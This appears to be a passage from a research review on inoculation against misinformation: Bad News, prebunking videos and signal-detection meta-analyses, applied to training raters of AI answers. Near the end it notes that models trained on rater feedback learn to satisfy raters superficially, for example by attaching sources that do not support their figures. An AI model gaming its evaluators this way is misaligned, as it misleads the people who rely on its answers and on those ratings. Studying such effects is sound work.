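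The best-known example is Bad News, a free browser game that more than a million people have played. *Re-examining the bad news game* explains that the player acts as someone who spreads misinformation and tries to gain followers and credibility. The player sees posts that look like tweets and chooses what to do next. The game rewards choices that use any of six techniques: discrediting opponents, using emotional language, setting groups against each other, impersonating people, spreading conspiracy theories and provoking outrage. It encourages players who avoid these techniques to try them, and a player who finishes has earned a badge for each one.

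### Trials of short videos

Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, made five videos of about 90 seconds, each on a single misleading technique. Each video opens with a warning that viewers may encounter misleading content, then explains why the technique misleads and shows a harmless, funny example. The video on incoherent arguments takes its example from the cartoon *Family Guy*.

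In five experiments, 5,416 Americans watched either one of these videos or a neutral one, then rated ten social media posts that the researchers had written. About half the posts used the technique, and the rest were similar but neutral. All five videos made people better at telling which posts used the technique, by 0.28 to 0.68 standard deviations. The gains in telling trustworthy from untrustworthy posts were smaller, from 0.10 to 0.32 standard deviations, and one of the five was not significant.

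These results may not carry over to judging whether something is true, because the manipulative posts did not have to be false. An AI answer can also be wrong without using emotional language, so a rater who spots every emotional appeal could still miss a made-up medicine dose.

Roozenbeek and colleagues also ran two of the videos as YouTube advertisements. Within 24 hours of watching, some viewers each answered one question about which technique, if any, a headline contained. A matched group who had not seen the videos answered the same questions. Across 22,632 answers, the viewers did better, but the difference (h = 0.09) was just below the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter (0.10). If half of people would otherwise answer a question correctly, this difference would raise that share by about 4.5 percentage points.

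*Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect from a later field test on Instagram, which targeted 375,597 British users aged 18 to 34 with a 19-second video about fearmongering. The weakened example was a fake headline, "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer". One to ten days later, 806 people answered a two-option question about a made-up headline. In the treatment group, 59.6 per cent correctly identified emotional manipulation, compared with 38.2 per cent in the control group. The gap was still about 22 points five months later, though the people surveyed then were probably different.

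The Instagram groups may have differed from the start, because Instagram did not allow full randomisation and the treatment group included only people who had watched at least half the video. The researchers got 403 answers from each group, but had to target 188,137 people in the control group and only 45,285 in the treatment group. They think any bias from choosing to answer was the same in both groups, but the fourfold difference in response rates makes that doubtful.

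Neither field test included a non-manipulative headline. In the Instagram test, someone who called everything manipulative after watching the video would have received a perfect score.

People may also fail to use what they have learned when nobody asks them to. *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (Wang, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people who had learned to recognise emotional manipulation noticed it unprompted, and found only a limited benefit. Someone who skims an agent's log before approving its next step is in much the same position as someone scrolling through a feed.

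### Better judgment or more suspicion

Early studies of the game Bad News reported that players rated fake headlines as less reliable after playing. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed such studies with a method that measures the ability to tell true headlines from false ones (sensitivity) separately from the general tendency to rate headlines as unreliable (criterion). With two exceptions, the players had become more suspicious of all headlines but no better at telling them apart. The table gives some of the changes, in standard deviations, from *Re-examining the bad news game*. An asterisk marks a change that could be due to chance.

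| Participants in the study | Gain in telling true from false | Increase in suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| About 14,200 online players | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| 1,216 online players | 0.02* | 0.37 |
| 198 paid participants | 0.09* | 0.47 |
| 118 paid participants | 0.12* | 1.40 |
| 110 paid participants | 0.20* | 0.87 |
| 1,002 adults from Indian universities | 0.45 | 0.15 |

The three studies with paid participants included control groups, and the figures are for the people who played the game. In the study with 118 people, suspicion also rose in the control group, by 0.55, so the game did not cause all of the increase.

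Both exceptions have other possible explanations. In the largest study, the true headlines were so well known that players already rated them near the top of the scale, while the researchers had made up the false ones. In the Indian study, everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another after it, and the second may have been easier. *Re-examining the bad news game* repeated this study with 150 Indian participants, about half of whom saw the sets in the opposite order. Neither sensitivity nor suspicion changed significantly. The sample was too small to rule out a slight benefit, and each test contained only two true headlines.

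Two of that paper's three authors also carried out the 2023 reanalysis, so it is not independent support. But it lists a Canadian experiment by other researchers, in which 353 undergraduates became more suspicious and no better at telling true news from false. It also suggests that the game might fail because players get little practice at recognising true news, and because reputable newspapers use some of the same techniques, such as polarised coverage.

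Supporters of inoculation answered with a larger analysis. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that games and videos both improved sensitivity without shifting the criterion.

Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* praises the analysis for its open data and preregistration but notes that all 33 experiments came from the inoculation researchers' own group. If the false headlines in those experiments had unrealistically clear signs of falsehood, people could learn to spot the signs without getting better at judging real news. Pooling more experiments of the same kind would not reveal this problem.

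A preprint, *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, reaches the opposite conclusion, based on 30 experiments with 30,530 people. Its supplementary results compare several kinds of training with no training. In the table below, a negative change in $c$ means more suspicion, as in earlier sections, and brackets show 95 per cent intervals.

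| Method | Change in $d'$ | Change in $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| Inoculation | 0.00 (−0.13 to 0.14) | −0.10 (−0.21 to −0.01) |
| Media literacy lessons | +0.08 (0.00 to 0.16) | −0.11 (−0.16 to −0.05) |
| Payment for correct answers | +0.20 (0.09 to 0.31) | +0.02 (−0.05 to 0.09) |

Only 729 people in this comparison had received inoculation, and the interval for sensitivity includes a modest gain. The sensitivity results in the preprint and in Simchon and colleagues' analysis may therefore differ less than the two summaries suggest.

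The baseline evaluator from the earlier examples catches 80 per cent of false items and wrongly rejects 20 per cent of true ones. If such changes applied to this evaluator, then out of 1,000 items, 50 of them false, inoculation would lead to one or two more false items being caught and about 29 more true items being wrongly rejected. With payment, the evaluator would catch about one more false item and wrongly reject about 29 fewer true ones.

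An investigator would notice the difference more than a developer would. In Rad and colleagues' model, $H-F$ sets the pace of training. It stays at 0.60 after inoculation and rises to 0.65 with payment.

The evidence for videos is better than for games. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed only games, and the laboratory trials of videos included neutral posts as well as manipulative ones. In *Development and validation of six inoculation videos that prebunk manipulation tactics*, Biddlestone, Roozenbeek and colleagues tested three more videos with 1,583 people. They found that all three helped people detect manipulative content without changing how they saw other content, but only the video on polarisation significantly improved their ability to tell the two apart.

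Another meta-analysis, from 2023, also supports inoculation, and a consensus statement by the American Psychological Association cites it. *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation* (Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues, 2025) raises serious doubts about the meta-analysis's methods. Until researchers outside the dispute test inoculation videos on a large and varied set of true and false items, an organisation should assume that inoculation will make its evaluators somewhat more suspicious, and measure whether it has any other effect.

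### How long the effects last

*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 11,759 people. The experiments tested a text about the scientific consensus on climate change, the Bad News game and a video about emotional manipulation, according to Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer*. The text and the video could still have an effect after a month, while the game's effect seemed to fade sooner. Boosters, follow-up sessions designed to refresh people's memory of the lesson, made the protection last longer.

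Memory may also explain why the Instagram result lasted five months. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that a short message about a single technique is easier to remember than a lesson on six. They acknowledge that the people who answered the follow-up may have been unusually motivated.

According to the preprint's summary, people had improved at telling true from false three to four weeks after training. Its detailed results suggest that people without training improved too. The effect of inoculation compared with no training was 0.22 lower in $d'$ four weeks after the lesson than immediately after it. Different experiments contributed to each time point, so the difference may not mean that the effect faded.

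A developer could fit short reminders into raters' normal work, since it already has their attention and pays for their time. Someone who approves an agent's actions once a week would be harder to reach.

### Practice with feedback

Evaluators can also learn by judging items and then seeing the correct answers. The raters in Jain and colleagues' study became more accurate with experience, but the study did not isolate the effect of practice.

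Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, added feedback exercises to inoculation games. In one experiment, 2,558 people played Bad News, and some also did the exercises. Those who did them became only 0.06 standard deviations better at telling true from false, but their suspicion rose less, by 0.16 compared with 0.35 among people who only played. In another experiment, with 882 people, the ability to tell true from false rose by 0.19 and suspicion fell slightly. Feedback may help mainly by showing people when they have wrongly rejected something true.

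Practice without the game has worked less well on news. In an experiment by Modirrousta-Galian (2023), 282 Americans either practised on true and fake headlines with feedback, played Bad News or had no training. Afterwards, the groups did not differ significantly in their ability to tell true headlines from fake ones, measured as $d'$. The preprint's estimate for feedback is a gain of 0.15 in $d'$, but it is based on only 57 people, and the true gain could easily be zero.

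Training seems more promising for images. *Re-examining the bad news game* cites research in which practice with feedback markedly improved people's ability to tell AI-generated images from real ones. This may be because images from the same generator share visual patterns that people can learn to recognize without being able to describe them. True and false headlines may have no such difference to learn.

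If that is the reason, the gain may not carry over to images from other generators. Tan and colleagues' participants found some generators' images much harder to spot than others', so practice on one generator may do little to prepare people for another. An organisation that trains investigators this way would need to keep adding images from new generators and test people on generators they had not practised on.

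The share of fakes in the practice set also matters. Suppose the baseline evaluator practises on items of which half are false, then moves to work where only a fifth are. With the threshold that suited the practice set, the evaluator would be right 80 per cent of the time. The best threshold for the new work would raise that to 86 per cent without any gain in sensitivity, but the evaluator would then catch only about half the false items. An organisation that fears missed forgeries more than false alarms would want a threshold between the two.

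In the preprint, paying people for correct answers gave the clearest gain, though the gain was about 0.33 smaller among people over 50 than among those aged 18 to 29. Bonuses may affect raters less than survey participants, since they did little for Recchia and colleagues' freelancers or Jain and colleagues' raters. A bonus can make people try harder at headlines they could judge well with more thought, but it doesn't give them evidence they lack.

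### Visual flaws and source checks

Instructors can also teach people to look for particular flaws in synthetic faces, such as mismatched earrings or distorted teeth. A list of flaws is quick to learn and gives investigators specific details to cite in a report. But developers keep removing these flaws, so a face that passes every check on an older list may still be synthetic.

Such a list could also lead investigators to reject genuine evidence, as when participants in Tan and colleagues' study mistook creases in real receipts for signs of forgery. Training therefore needs to include genuine images with odd features, so that people learn which oddities ordinary cameras and printers produce.

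Evaluators can avoid much of this problem by looking beyond the source itself. They open other pages to find out who published a website or video and whether anyone reliable has confirmed it, instead of studying it for signs of falsehood. This method does not depend on how good the forgery looks, so a new image generator should do little to weaken it.

Whether searching helps an evaluator depends on what they find. In Aslett and colleagues' study, searching made participants more likely to believe false articles. Training would therefore have to cover how to search as well as when, including looking up the publisher separately from the claim.

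### What might suit AI raters

None of these trials had people rate AI answers, so any advice for raters is an inference. Emotional language is seldom a rater's main problem. A likelier one is trusting an answer because its irrelevant details check out, as Recchia and colleagues' freelancers may have done. A lesson on that mistake could follow the usual steps of inoculation:

1. **Warning.** Raters learn that an answer can be right about everything they can easily look up and wrong about the point that decides the question.
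2. **Weakened example.** They see an answer to a translation question that correctly explains the words both options share, then chooses the wrong option.
3. **Refutation.** They see why the shared words could not settle the matter, and look up the verbs on which the options differ.

A similar lesson could show evaluators the invented statistics that helped persuade one of Wen and colleagues' raters. A simple warning that AI answers can be persuasive and wrong would take less work to prepare, but the general warnings about deepfakes mostly made people doubt genuine videos too.

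Teaching raters to judge style carries an extra risk when their ratings are used to train a model, because the model adapts to whatever they penalise. If raters learn to mark down figures without a source, the model may learn to attach a source that does not support them. In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, models soon avoided a format that the checker rejected. Raters who learned to distrust urgent language might also mark down a correct answer that tells someone to go to hospital immediately. It is safer to teach raters to check the point that decides whether an answer is correct, because a model cannot easily satisfy them without getting that point right.

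A trial could test this by randomly assigning raters to the full lesson, a bare warning, practice with feedback or no training. All raters would then judge AI answers that specialists had already checked, including answers from models not used in the training, and would do so again a month later. The researchers would report the shares of wrong and right answers that raters rejected, along with $d'$ and $c$.

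Such a trial need not be large. Suppose each rater judges 20 right and 20 wrong answers, catches about 70 per cent of the wrong ones and wrongly rejects about 30 per cent of the right ones. If raters' true sensitivity ($d'$) varies with a standard deviation of 0.5, about 170 raters in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gain of 0.2. The developer could then fit a separate reward model to each group's ratings and compare how often each model scores the correct answer higher.
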